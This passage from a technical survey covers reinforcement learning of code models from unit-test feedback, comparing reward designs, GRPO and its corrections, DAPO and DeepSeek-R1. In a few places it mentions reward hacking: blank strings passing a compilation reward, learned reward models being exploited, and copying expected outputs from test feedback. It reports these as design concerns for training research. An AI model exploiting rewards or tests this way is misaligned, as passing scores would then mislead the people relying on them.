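| Both, without the greedy baseline | 1.36 | 1.94 |
| Both, without the critic | 1.62 | 2.44 |
| Both, with baseline and critic | 2.20 | 3.10 |

Only the complete recipe improved on the starting model, by 0.2 points, or ten problems out of 5,000. Removing either the baseline or the critic meant that training on test results made the model worse. The complete recipe also raised pass@1 from 1.12 to 1.44 on GPT-Neo, an open model with 2.7 billion parameters, so the gain was not limited to CodeT5.

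Gorinski, Zimmer and colleagues (2023) had less success with critics that score each token. In preliminary experiments for *Automatic Unit Test Data Generation and Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Code Synthesis*, they found that such scores didn't help and in many cases did harm. They suspected this was because the critic is trained to score whole programs but then used to score every token. Their own critic gives each program one score, which serves as the baseline. They reported improvements of up to 4.3 percent over models trained with standard PPO or CodeRL.

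### PPOCoder: similarity as an extra reward

In *Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Shojaee, Jain and colleagues (2023) replaced CodeRL's update with PPO. In their system, PPOCoder, a value network predicts the reward at each token, and a KL penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. CodeRL had used continued imitation for that purpose.

The PPOCoder paper treats test results as too sparse a signal, because a result arrives only once per program. PPOCoder therefore adds two measures of similarity to a reference solution. The first is the share of subtrees in the reference's syntax tree that also occur in the generated program's tree. The second is the share of matching data-flow edges, which record where each variable gets its value.

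Each measure runs from 0 to 1, and PPOCoder adds both, unweighted, to CodeRL's four rewards. A wrong program can therefore outscore a correct one. A near-copy of the reference that fails a test but scores 0.9 on both measures gets −0.3 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.5. A correct program that takes another approach and scores only 0.2 on both gets 1.0 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.4. This brings back part of the problem with text comparison that running the tests was meant to solve.

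PPOCoder's largest gains came on tasks that had no tests, where the reward used compilation instead. Shojaee and colleagues removed the last 25 tokens from Python functions and had the model fill them in. The share of completed functions that compiled rose from 52.14 percent with CodeT5 alone to 97.68 percent with PPOCoder, but the share of completions identical to the original rose only from 42.61 to 42.63 percent. Because there were no tests, the experiment did not measure how many of the newly compiling functions were correct.

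A compilation reward is also easy to exploit. An earlier system, *CompCoder*, rewarded only compilation, and its paper, *Compilable Neural Code Generation with Compiler Feedback* (2022), warned that even a blank string compiles. PPOCoder's KL penalty and similarity terms discourage that shortcut, and its completions stayed about as close to the original code as CodeT5's.

Where tests were available, PPOCoder had little advantage over CodeRL. With the same base model, its pass@1 on APPS was 1.74 and CodeRL's was 1.71, a difference of one or two problems. On MBPP, a set of 974 short Python problems that neither system had trained on, PPOCoder's pass@80 was 68.2 and CodeRL's was 63.0. Shojaee and colleagues credited this difference to the KL penalty and PPO. But Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *RLTF*, listed CodeRL at 68.1 on the same problems, only 0.1 below PPOCoder.

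### RLTF: fresh samples and penalties for single lines

Liu and colleagues classed CodeRL as offline, although the model had written its own samples. Their own system, RLTF ("reinforcement learning from unit test feedback"), is online. One copy of the model keeps writing and testing programs while another trains on the most recent 6,400. Every 50 steps, new programs replace the oldest ones. A generated program with a memory error could freeze the APPS test software and stop the supply of samples. Liu and colleagues solved this by running the tests in separate processes.

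RLTF keeps CodeRL's four rewards and adds a reward that rises with the share of tests passed:

R = −0.3 + 1.3 × (tests passed / all tests)

A program that passes half of its tests gets a reward of 0.35. For both kinds of reward, the baseline is the reward of the best program the model has written so far for that problem. So once the model has solved a problem, another correct program gets a return of 0, and every failure gets a negative return.

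RLTF also uses the line number in an error message. If a program stops because of an undefined variable or an index out of range, RLTF applies an extra penalty of −0.3 only to the tokens of the line that caused the error. If the program runs out of time or recurses too deeply, the penalty applies to the whole program, because no single line is at fault. RLTF scales up the penalty on a line so that its total weight equals that of a penalty on the whole program. In a program of 200 tokens with an error on a line of ten, each of those ten tokens gets −0.3 × 20 = −6. A program that runs but prints the wrong answer produces no error message, so this method cannot locate its mistake.

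Liu and colleagues tested the two changes on APPS, separately and together. With CodeT5, CodeRL's rewards and a fixed collection of samples, pass@5 was 3.43%. Online sampling alone raised it to 3.50%, the additional rewards alone to 3.53%, and both together to 3.78%. With imitation alone, pass@1 was 1.30%. It rose to 1.37% with CodeRL's rewards, then to 1.41% with the penalties on lines, and then to 1.45% with the credit for tests passed. The score rose at each step, but the total gain in pass@1 was seven or eight problems in 5,000, and the tables have no error bars. CodeGen, a larger model with 2.7 billion parameters, improved more, from 1.64% to 2.04%.

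The exact size of the penalty on a line made little difference. Pass@1 was between 1.36 and 1.40 for every value from −0.1 to −0.5, compared with 1.31 for a penalty of zero.

Liu and colleagues also tested CodeRL's released model, using random sampling without Critic Sampling. It scored 1.30 on pass@1 and 3.32 on pass@5, while their own model trained only by imitation scored 1.30 and 3.39, so CodeRL's reinforcement learning produced no measurable gain in this test. Pass@1 was much higher in CodeRL's own ablations, probably because they used beam search, which favors the model's most probable outputs.

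### StepCoder: starting near the end of a solution

The next system, *StepCoder* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2024), addressed the rarity of correct programs directly. The paper notes that a long program is correct only if the model gets every conditional statement right, so the chance of success shrinks with each one. If a solution has three conditionals and the model gets each right with probability 0.4, it gets all three right only 6.4 percent of the time. If the first two are already written correctly, it succeeds 40 percent of the time.

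StepCoder begins training with most of a reference solution in the prompt, and the model writes only the end. Each time the model's success rate on a problem passes a threshold, the starting point moves back to an earlier conditional, until the model writes the whole program from the problem statement. To save time, StepCoder moves back several conditionals at once, so a solution with nine of them takes three stages.

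StepCoder's other change is to leave code that the tests never execute out of the training update. In one APPS solution that Dou and colleagues examined, a test input executed only 75 percent of the code, so its result could not show whether the rest was correct. Excluding unexecuted code limits the harm from false passes, because training no longer reinforces a wrong branch that no test reaches.

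Dou and colleagues also found that some APPS problems had missing outputs, broken reference solutions or incorrect expected results. They built APPS+, a manually checked set of 7,456 problems with an average of three tests each. The checking makes the expected outputs more reliable, but three tests can still miss many errors.

The StepCoder paper is the only one of the five to train several of these methods from the same base model, the 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder-Instruct. Before this training, the model's pass@1 on APPS+ was 29.2 percent. Training it to imitate the reference solutions raised this to 29.8, plain PPO to 31.7, PPOCoder to 32.1, RLTF to 32.7 and StepCoder to 36.1. StepCoder scored 34.6 without the gradual lengthening of the task and 35.5 without the masking of unexecuted code. On the hardest problems, StepCoder scored 8.6 percent and plain PPO 5.0, or about 12 and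 7 problems out of 140.

After imitation training on APPS+, the model's score on HumanEval fell from 78.0 to 55.5 percent. The reward-based methods mostly avoided such losses. Plain PPO left the score at 78.0, and StepCoder raised it to 78.7, a gain of one problem. On MBPP, StepCoder raised pass@1 from 64.2 to 67.0 percent.

### RLEF: several attempts before one reward

During training, all these systems have the model write a program once, and the test results affect it only through updates to its parameters. *RLEF* (Gehring, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) also adds the results to the prompt as text, so the model can use them in another attempt. The Meta team trained the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 Instruct on CodeContests, the dataset released with AlphaCode.

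Each training episode is a conversation that starts with a problem. The model writes a Python program, and the system runs it on the example tests. If a test fails, the system returns either the input, the expected output and the program's output, or an error message or a note that the program ran out of time or memory. The model then writes another program, with its earlier attempts and their results still in the prompt. The conversation ends when a program passes the example tests or after the third attempt.

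After the last attempt, the system runs that program on all the tests, including the hidden ones. The reward is +1 if the program passes them all and −1 if it fails any. A response without valid code receives a penalty of 0.2, because in early experiments the models sometimes wrote invalid code in the attempts before the last. Keeping the hidden tests out of the conversation prevents the model from earning the reward by copying expected outputs from the feedback into its next program.

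Gehring and colleagues trained the models with PPO and a KL penalty. The value network predicts the reward once per response, and all the tokens in that response share one advantage. RLEF needs only tests, and unlike the four earlier systems, it doesn't need reference solutions.

In one example conversation from the paper, the problem gives two integers, l and r, and asks for the largest remainder from dividing a by b, where l ≤ b ≤ a ≤ r. For the range from 8 to 26, the trained 70-billion-parameter model's first program printed 13 instead of 12. Its second program tried every possible b, which gives the right answer but took too long on a range of almost a billion numbers. The third computed the answer directly and passed every test.

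The main measure was 1@3, the share of problems solved with one submission after generating at most three programs. On the CodeContests test set, RLEF raised it from 27.5 to 40.1 percent (38.0 in the paper's running text) for the larger model and from 10.5 to 16.0 percent for the smaller one. AlphaCode's largest model had solved 16.4 percent with a thousand samples and ten submissions per problem. Much of the difference from AlphaCode comes from the base model, since the larger Llama model already solved 27.5 percent before this training.

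The larger model's gain was smaller with a budget of 100 programs and ten submissions, where its score rose from 50.3 to 54.5 percent. Gehring and colleagues took this as further evidence that reinforcement learning can reduce the variety of a model's outputs.

### Did the models use the feedback?

The higher scores seem to come at least partly from using the test results, not only from better first attempts or varied guesses. Before training, the feedback helped little. The smaller model solved 11.8 percent of the test problems with three independent attempts and 10.5 percent with three attempts in a conversation, where it often repeated the same program. After RLEF, it solved 9.7 percent with independent attempts and 16.0 percent in conversation. The larger model improved from 26.2 to 30.3 percent with independent attempts and from 27.4 to 40.1 percent in conversation.

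Gehring and colleagues then gave the trained models false feedback, taken from a wrong program for an unrelated problem. The success rate of a single conversation fell, and the drop was larger when the models were allowed more attempts within it. The chance that at least one of ten conversations succeeded fell only slightly. The models still produced a variety of programs, some correct, but they repaired their mistakes less reliably. This is good evidence that the trained models used the content of the feedback.

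Further controls changed the training of the smaller model, which scored 16.0 percent with the full method:

- Training on single attempts gave 10.9 percent when the model was then tested in conversation.
- Training on three attempts without showing the results also gave 10.9 percent. This control removed the early stop as well, so a model could replace a correct program with a wrong one, and the missing feedback may not explain the whole loss.
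- Imitating successful conversations by the larger model gave 10.0 percent, despite more than 300,000 examples.
- Adding a separate repair model, in the manner of CodeRL, to the model trained on single attempts gave 12.6 percent.
- Predicting the reward at every token, instead of once per response, gave 13.7 percent.

The last result agrees with Gorinski and colleagues' finding that finer-grained credit assignment is not always better. It does not directly contradict CodeRL's ablation, because CodeRL's critic predicts the type of test outcome, while RLEF's value network predicts the reward.

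### Comparing the five designs

| System | Reward | When the model writes its samples | How credit is assigned | Base model | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeRL | −1.0, −0.6, −0.3 or +1.0 | Before reward training | Critic weights each token | CodeT5, 770M | APPS pass@1: 2.00 to 2.20; 2.69 with Critic Sampling |
| PPOCoder | CodeRL's four, plus up to 1 each for syntax and data flow | During training | Value network at each token | CodeT5, 770M | APPS pass@1: 1.74, against 1.71 for CodeRL |
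| RLTF | CodeRL's four, plus −0.3 for an error and −0.3 to +1.0 for the share of tests passed | During training | Extra penalty on the faulty line | CodeT5, 770M | APPS pass@1: 1.30 to 1.45 |
| StepCoder | CodeRL's four | During training, at first from partial solutions | Only executed tokens count | DeepSeek-Coder-Instruct, 6.7B | APPS+ pass@1: 29.2 to 36.1 |
| RLEF | +1 or −1 at the end; −0.2 for invalid code | During training, up to three per conversation | One advantage per response | Llama 3.1 Instruct, 8B and 70B | CodeContests 1@3: 27.5 to 40.1 (70B) |

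Readers cannot rank the designs by the last column, because the base models differ in size by a factor of up to 90 and the results come from three sets of problems. Scores also vary between evaluations of the same model on the same problems. These papers report CodeRL's pass@1 on APPS as 2.69, 2.20, 1.71 and 1.30. PPOCoder's developers had not released their APPS code and models, so Liu and colleagues could not test it and instead scaled down its published scores in line with their own lower figures for CodeRL. StepCoder's comparison avoids most of these flaws, but its developers ran the competing methods themselves, and none of these papers repeats the experiment with another base model.

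There is also little evidence for graded penalties. PPOCoder, RLTF and StepCoder adopted CodeRL's four reward values, and *Multi-Programming Language Sandbox for LLMs* (2024) used them with PPO, citing earlier work. None of the five systems' main experiments replaced the four values with a plain pass-or-fail reward while keeping everything else the same. RLTF's results suggest that some extra penalty for errors helps a little and that its size hardly matters.

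The clearest change was in how programs failed. CodeRL's programs had fewer compile errors but more runtime errors. RLTF produced fewer programs that stopped with an error and more that passed, but also more that ran and gave a wrong answer. This fits the reward design, in which a program that fails a test receives a reward 0.7 higher than one that doesn't compile, even though both are wrong.

Graded penalties make most sense for a weak model, because nearly all its samples fail and a pass-or-fail reward would score them the same. RLEF obtained large gains with a nearly pass-or-fail reward, but it started from much stronger models and gave them three attempts, so it does not show that grading was unnecessary for CodeT5. Grading also did not solve the problem of sparse rewards. *Process-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2025) still listed sparse rewards and unstable training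 as weaknesses of CodeRL, PPOCoder and RLTF. Direct comparisons of pass-or-fail rewards with partial credit came later, on the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026.

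## 2024 to early 2025: Group-based training moves from mathematics to code

PPOCoder and RLEF both trained with PPO and took their baseline from a value network. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) instead has the model write several answers to the same problem and uses their average reward as the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced GRPO for mathematics in February 2024. Within a year DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind that work, was using it to train models on the results of running the programs they wrote, and by March 2025 other groups had published corrections to its formula.

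### From PPO to GRPO

For one answer y, PPO as Shao and colleagues write it maximizes

J = (1/|y|) Σₜ min( ρ(t) A(t), clip(ρ(t), 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A(t) )

The sum is over the answer's |y| tokens, and A(t) is the advantage of token t. PPO clips ρ(t), the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one, to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε.

To obtain A(t), the value network reads the answer up to token t and predicts the future reward. Shao and colleagues objected that this network is usually about as large as the policy, so it takes a lot of memory and computation. They added that it has to predict accurately at every token, although the reward normally arrives only after the last one.

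GRPO instead samples a group of G answers to the same problem and compares their rewards. The advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean) / std

where mean and std are the average and the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token of the answer gets this same advantage. GRPO keeps the rest of PPO's objective, averages it over the group and subtracts a KL penalty with weight β:

J = (1/G) Σᵢ (1/|yᵢ|) Σₜ [ min( ρᵢ(t) Aᵢ, clip(ρᵢ(t), 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ ) − β Dᵢ(t) ]

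With PPO, the standard practice was to subtract the KL penalty from the reward at each token, which mixes it into the advantages. GRPO keeps the two apart. At each token, it estimates the divergence as

D = r − log r − 1

where r is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the current model's. The estimate is never negative, because log r is at most r − 1. It is also right on average. Over tokens drawn from the current model, r averages 1, which leaves the average of −log r, and that is the KL divergence by definition. In the gradient, the penalty adds β(r − 1) to the token's advantage. Shao and colleagues set β to 0.04, so if a token had become twice as likely as under the reference model (r = 0.5), the penalty lowered its advantage by 0.02.

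### What a group of eight teaches

Suppose a model writes eight programs for a problem, and each earns a reward of 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise. If two pass, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each passing program gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failing one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The advantages in a group always add up to zero, so the two passes together weigh as much as the six failures.

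If all eight programs pass, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is 0. The same happens if all eight fail. (Implementations add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing zero by zero.) Apart from the KL penalty, such a group teaches the model nothing, however much computation went into sampling it. If each program passes with probability p, the chance of this is

p^G + (1 − p)^G

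If a model solves a problem 5 percent of the time, the chance that all attempts in a group get the same result, and so give no training signal, is 66 percent with groups of 8 and 4 percent with groups of 64. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) applied this calculation to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 mathematics problems that Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times each. With groups of 8, 44 percent of the problems would give no signal. Larger groups help only up to a point, because the model had solved 11.2 percent of the problems either every time or never.

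The formula also suggests why the method suited the models of 2024 better than those of 2022. CodeT5, the base model of CodeRL, solved about 2 percent of APPS problems on its first attempt. At that average pass rate, at least 85 percent of groups of eight would contain no correct program, and more if the successes were concentrated on a few problems.

### What dividing by the standard deviation does

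Subtracting the mean is the familiar baseline. The division is a larger change, because it alters what training maximizes. Take 0/1 rewards, a problem with pass rate p, and a large group. The group's mean is then close to p and its standard deviation close to √(p(1 − p)). A baseline leaves the expected gradient as it was, and the expected reward is p itself, so the average update is

E[ (R − p) ∇log π ] / √(p(1 − p)) = ∇p / √(p(1 − p))

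For each problem, the plain policy gradient is ∇p, where p is the model's pass rate on that problem. GRPO multiplies this gradient by 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 for a problem the model solves half the time and 4.6 for one it solves 5 or 95 percent of the time. This weight is the derivative of 2 arcsin √p, so with large groups GRPO maximizes the average of 2 arcsin √p over the training problems rather than their average pass rate. Bay and Yearick credit this result to Thrampoulidis and colleagues.

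It is easy to read too much into the weight. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes GRPO as giving the most attention to problems that are almost decided and very little to evenly split ones. That is true of the largest single advantages but not of the update as a whole, because ∇p itself tends to shrink as p nears 0 or 1. Bay and Yearick proved that if k of the G answers pass, and if clipping, the KL penalty and answer lengths are left aside, the group's update is exactly

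(√(k(G − k)) / G) × (s₊ − s₋)

Here s₊ is the average gradient of the log-probability over the passing answers, and s₋ is the same average over the failing ones. The first factor is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Subtracting the mean without also dividing by the standard deviation would square this factor.

| Passes out of 8 | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure | Size factor with the division | Without it |
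|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |

An evenly split group still counts the most. With division by the standard deviation, a group of eight with one pass counts for two thirds as much as an even split, and without it, for less than half as much. Small groups further weaken the effect of the division, because on very hard or very easy problems, every sample in a group often fails or every sample passes. Bay and Yearick simulated training on problems as difficult as those in Big-Math. With groups of eight, problems with pass rates below 10 or above 90 percent received 17.0 percent of the total update under GRPO and 14.3 percent without the division. With very large groups, the shares would be 24.7 and 13.9 percent.

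### DeepSeekMath's experiments

Shao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 144,000 questions related to the GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems) datasets. The model wrote 64 answers to each question. They updated the model only once per batch, so the ratio ρ was always 1 and the clipping in the formula had no effect.

The reward came from a learned model. Shao and colleagues checked answers by rule to label the model's training data, and the model then scored the policy's answers, so the reward was not verifiable by the definition used here. Because a learned model gives graded scores, even a group of eight wrong answers contains differences that GRPO can reinforce. The weight 1/√(p(1 − p)) from the formulas above holds only for rewards of 0 and 1, so it does not apply here.

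Accuracy rose from 82.9 to 88.2 percent on GSM8K and from 46.8 to 51.7 percent on MATH. It also rose from 84.6 to 88.8 percent on CMATH, a set of Chinese school problems that this training did not include. The gain came from producing correct answers more reliably, because pass@k did not improve.

Shao and colleagues used a model with 1.3 billion parameters to compare GRPO with online rejection fine-tuning, in which the model imitates its own correct answers and ignores the wrong ones. GRPO did better, and it improved further when each step of the reasoning was scored instead of only the final answer. These comparisons did not include PPO, the algorithm GRPO was meant to replace. DeepSeek later published a comparison with PPO on MATH, using a 16-billion-parameter model. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO when one of PPO's settings was left at a common default, but came close after tuning.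 On this evidence, GRPO's main advantage is that it uses fewer computing resources and needs less tuning.

DeepSeekMath thus contributed the algorithm. It did not reward programs for passing tests.

### DeepSeek-Coder-V2: a reward model trained on test results

DeepSeek first applied GRPO to code in *DeepSeek-Coder-V2* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2024). The team collected about 40,000 code and mathematics problems, with test cases for every code problem. Some problems had too few tests to rule out false passes, which would have made a raw pass-or-fail reward noisy, so the team trained a reward model on the test results and used its scores for GRPO.

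They compared the two rewards on two in-house sets of problems, one of them in Chinese, from LeetCode, a programming practice site. Training with the reward model clearly outperformed training with the raw results, and they used the reward model in all later experiments.

Zhu and colleagues said that a reward model trained on noisy test results was more robust and generalized better than the raw results themselves. This may be because the model learns from many problems at once, so a false pass on one problem need not override what it has learned from correct and incorrect programs elsewhere. The reward model may also help GRPO because it can rank eight programs that all pass or all fail, whereas the raw results would give every program in that group zero advantage. The published comparison cannot separate these explanations.

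The finished 236-billion-parameter model solved 90.2 percent of HumanEval and 43.4 percent of LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent contest problems. Further pretraining on 6 trillion tokens also contributed to those scores, so they are weak evidence of how the choice of reward affected performance.

### DeepSeek-R1: back to the tests themselves

Seven months later, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, made the opposite choice. They trained two reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The first, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, and went straight to reinforcement learning without imitating any worked solutions. Its reward was the sum of two parts with equal weight:

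- an accuracy reward, which depends on whether the final answer to a mathematics problem matches the reference or how a program does on a fixed set of test cases
- a format reward for putting the reasoning between two specified tags

Guo and colleagues used no learned reward model for reasoning problems. They had observed that such models were open to reward hacking in large-scale training, and retraining them would have taken a lot of computation and complicated the process. They did use a learned helpfulness reward in the last training stage of the second model, DeepSeek-R1, but only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training on it could lead to hacking. That reward scored general conversation rather than programs, so this is only indirect evidence against the kind of reward model that Zhu and colleagues had found useful.

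Better tests weakened the earlier objection. For 7,655 contest problems whose original tests were not public, DeepSeek prompted an earlier model to write programs that generate test inputs, including large ones meant to make slow solutions exceed the time limit. The researchers then ran human submissions on these tests, using correct submissions to find invalid tests and incorrect ones to find tests that caught real mistakes. The paper describes this procedure when discussing examples for imitation. The code problems for reinforcement learning consisted of 17,000 contest problems with hidden tests and 8,000 bugs from GitHub projects with unit tests.

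The two papers' choices are compatible. A reward model may help when tests are few and training is short, but hurt when tests are thorough and training runs for thousands of steps, which gives the policy time to exploit the reward model's weaknesses. DeepSeek did not publish an experiment comparing the two rewards on R1.

The table shows code scores at successive stages of R1's training, with R1-Zero for comparison. Scores on LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, are the percentages of problems solved.

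| Model or stage | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces rating | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero: reinforcement learning only | 50.0 | 1444 | 43.2 |
| R1 after imitating a few thousand examples | 57.5 | 1534 | 39.6 |
| After reinforcement learning on reasoning problems | 63.5 | 1687 | 44.6 |
| After imitating about 800,000 examples | 64.6 | 1746 | 45.6 |
| After reinforcement learning on reasoning and general requests | 65.9 | 2029 | 49.2 |

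The step from the second row to the third is the best evidence for rule-based rewards. It added 6 points on LiveCodeBench and 153 points to the Codeforces rating. That training stage mixed code with mathematics, science and logic problems, so the share of the gain that came from running tests is unknown. Guo and colleagues used less reinforcement learning for software engineering because evaluating each attempt took too long.

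R1's settings also changed GRPO in practice. The researchers sampled 16 answers per problem, set β to only 0.001, and replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps instead of keeping it frozen. In the first stage of R1's reinforcement learning, they set ε to 10, so the upper limit on the ratio was 11 and the lower limit, −9, could never apply. They reported that a smaller ε cut off the gradient for many tokens and hurt performance, while a larger one could make training unstable.

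Long reasoning was another reason to avoid a value network, which has to predict the final reward from a partial answer. That is hard when a model checks its work, because the model may contradict at the end what it wrote at the start.

### Dr. GRPO: removing both divisions

R1-Zero's answers grew steadily longer during training, and many researchers took this as a sign that the model was learning to reflect. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) pointed to the factor 1/|yᵢ| in GRPO's objective as another possible cause.

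Suppose two wrong answers each have an advantage of −0.58, and one has 100 tokens while the other has 1,000. Dividing by length gives each token of the short answer −0.0058 and each token of the long one −0.00058. Lengthening a wrong answer can therefore reduce the penalty on each token. Among correct answers, shorter ones get stronger reinforcement per token.

Their correction, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO done right"), removes this division and the division by the standard deviation:

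J = (1/G) Σᵢ (1/L) Σₜ min( ρᵢ(t) Aᵢ, clip(ρᵢ(t), 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ ), with Aᵢ = Rᵢ − mean

L is a constant, such as the maximum length of an answer. The formula has no KL penalty, because Liu and colleagues saw no need to keep the model near its starting point when a rule computes the reward. It also doesn't divide by each answer's length or by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, because the derivation of the policy gradient requires neither. Apart from the clipping, the formula is the policy gradient with the group's average reward as its baseline.

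Liu and colleagues also found the length bias in PPO code. All five of the widely used open-source implementations they examined divided by the length of the answer, although PPO's original objective does not. It is less clear whether the bias contributed to R1-Zero's long answers, because the objective Guo and colleagues published does not divide by length, though their software may have.

In the main experiment, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on questions from MATH, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Under both algorithms, answers grew longer as the reward rose. With GRPO, they kept growing after the reward began to rise more slowly, while Dr. GRPO limited this growth. On five mathematics tests, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter than GRPO's and its accuracy was about the same, so the correction's main benefit was using fewer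 tokens. Dr. GRPO removed both divisions at once, but the standard deviation is the same for every answer in a group, so dividing by it cannot by itself favor long wrong answers over short ones.

*Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025), an independent study, reports experiments in which models were trained on only their correct or only their incorrect answers. The differences in performance followed the same pattern with standard GRPO and with the version corrected for length bias, so the bias does not fully explain them.

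The case against dividing by the standard deviation is weaker. Liu and colleagues called the effect a "difficulty bias" because problems no longer count equally, but extra weight on hard problems can be useful. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, the hardest quarter of the problems reached an average pass rate of 0.99 with GRPO and 0.88 with Dr. GRPO after 150 steps. The simulation used one adjustable number per problem instead of a language model, so learning to solve one problem could not help with another. Removing the division also shrinks every update by at least half unless the learning rate is raised to compensate, which could account for part of the gap.

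### DAPO: asymmetric clipping and informative groups

A team from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong found problems with GRPO when it failed to reproduce a DeepSeek result. The team trained Qwen2.5-32B with standard GRPO and scored 30 percent on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, where DeepSeek had reported 47 percent from the same base model. The team's paper, *DAPO* (2025), describes the changes that raised the score to 50 percent. DAPO stands for "decoupled clip and dynamic sampling policy optimization".

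The decoupled clip addresses a loss of variety. During standard training, the model's answers to some problems soon became nearly identical. The team traced this partly to the upper clipping limit, which is proportional to a token's old probability. With ε = 0.2, a token with probability 0.01 gains nothing from rising above 0.012, while one with probability 0.9 has a limit of 1.08 and can rise freely. Unlikely tokens, which might open a new line of reasoning, thus have very little room to grow. DAPO sets separate limits:

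clip(ρ, 1 − 0.2, 1 + 0.28)

The rare token's probability can now rise to 0.0128 in one round of updates, much less than the 0.11 that R1's ε of 10 would allow. The team left the lower limit unchanged because loosening it would let training push the probabilities of unlikely tokens down to zero.

Dynamic sampling deals with groups that teach nothing. DAPO keeps a group only if

0 < number of correct answers < G

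and goes on sampling other problems until the batch is full. As a model improves, it solves more problems every time, so without this rule each batch contains fewer useful groups and the gradient becomes noisier. Discarding these groups loses no information from the rewards, since their advantages were all zero. But it does not help with problems that the model never solves, which simply drop out of the batch.

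DAPO also divides the loss by the total number of tokens in the group, Σᵢ|yᵢ|, so every token in a group counts equally. As in Dr. GRPO, this stops long wrong answers from receiving a smaller penalty per token than short ones in the same group, but a token still counts for less in a group of long answers than in a group of short ones. DAPO replaces the abrupt penalty for reaching the length limit with a gradual one. Answers of up to 16,384 tokens incur no penalty, and the deduction then rises linearly to 1 at 20,480 tokens. DAPO has no KL penalty, and unlike Dr. GRPO it still divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

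The team added the changes one at a time. The score rose from 30 to 36 percent when they ignored answers that hit the length limit, to 38 with the higher clipping limit, to 41 with the gradual length penalty, to 42 with equal weight for tokens, and to 50 with dynamic sampling. Dynamic sampling added the most, though it might have added less if it had come first. Each figure averages 32 attempts at the test, which reduces the noise from sampling answers but not from relying on a single training run. AIME also has only 30 problems.

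DAPO needed half as many update steps as DeepSeek's run, but that overstates the saving in computation, because dynamic sampling generates answers that it then discards. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) also warns about this extra computation. The DAPO team had already argued that the extra samples need not add much time, because the slowest answers usually determine how long a batch takes. In their own test, the model reached the same accuracy sooner with dynamic sampling than without it.

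### The corrections in later use

Neither correction has fully replaced GRPO. Bay and Yearick still called it the workhorse of this kind of training in July 2026. *What Broke & Why*, from November, presents the corrected versions as fixes for particular symptoms and recommends Dr. GRPO when answers keep getting longer without becoming more accurate.

*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) also builds on DAPO, keeping dynamic sampling and adding an advantage that depends on a problem's difficulty. Dr. GRPO has the opposite aim of weighting every problem equally. Researchers now choose whether to weight problems by difficulty according to the goal of training, and the pass@k objectives of 2025 include this weighting by design.

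Liu and colleagues and the DAPO team had tested their corrections only on mathematics. Pang, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Curriculum*, also applied DAPO's objective to code, with a pass-or-fail reward. They trained Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B first on mathematics alone and then on a mixture of six kinds of problem, including code. Reinforcement learning on mathematics alone lowered both models' code scores, and the mixed stage made up the loss. After both stages, Qwen3-4B solved 26.3 percent of LiveCodeBench problems, compared with 23.7 percent when it trained on the mixture from the start.

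## 2025 and 2026: Pass-or-fail and partial-credit rewards for reasoning models and coding agents

After DeepSeek-R1, several teams trained reasoning models for code with a plain pass-or-fail reward. The contest model DeepCoder, the repository agent DeepSWE and a contest model that NVIDIA trained in 2026 all used it. Other researchers objected that this reward wastes information, because a program that passes 99 of 100 tests gets the same 0 as one that doesn't compile. They designed rewards that also let the model learn from failed programs.

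### o1-ioi and o3 at the informatics olympiad

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a programming contest with six problems, each worth up to 100 points. The points are divided among subtasks with different limits on the input, so a correct but slow algorithm can earn part of the score. Contestants may submit up to 50 programs per problem.

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes two systems that tackled the 2024 problems in different ways. The first, o1-ioi, took part during the contest under the same rules as the human contestants. OpenAI had continued the reinforcement learning of its reasoning model o1 on difficult programming problems, and its engineers had designed a procedure for choosing submissions:

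- The model wrote 10,000 programs for each subtask. It also wrote programs that generated random test inputs and others that checked whether those inputs obeyed the rules.
- The system ran the 10,000 programs on 256 generated inputs and, like AlphaCode, clustered the ones with identical outputs.
- It ranked the clusters using a learned scoring function, with deductions for errors on the generated inputs and for failing the public tests. The engineers had tuned the deductions by simulating earlier olympiads.
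- It submitted programs from the best clusters, beginning with the hardest subtask.

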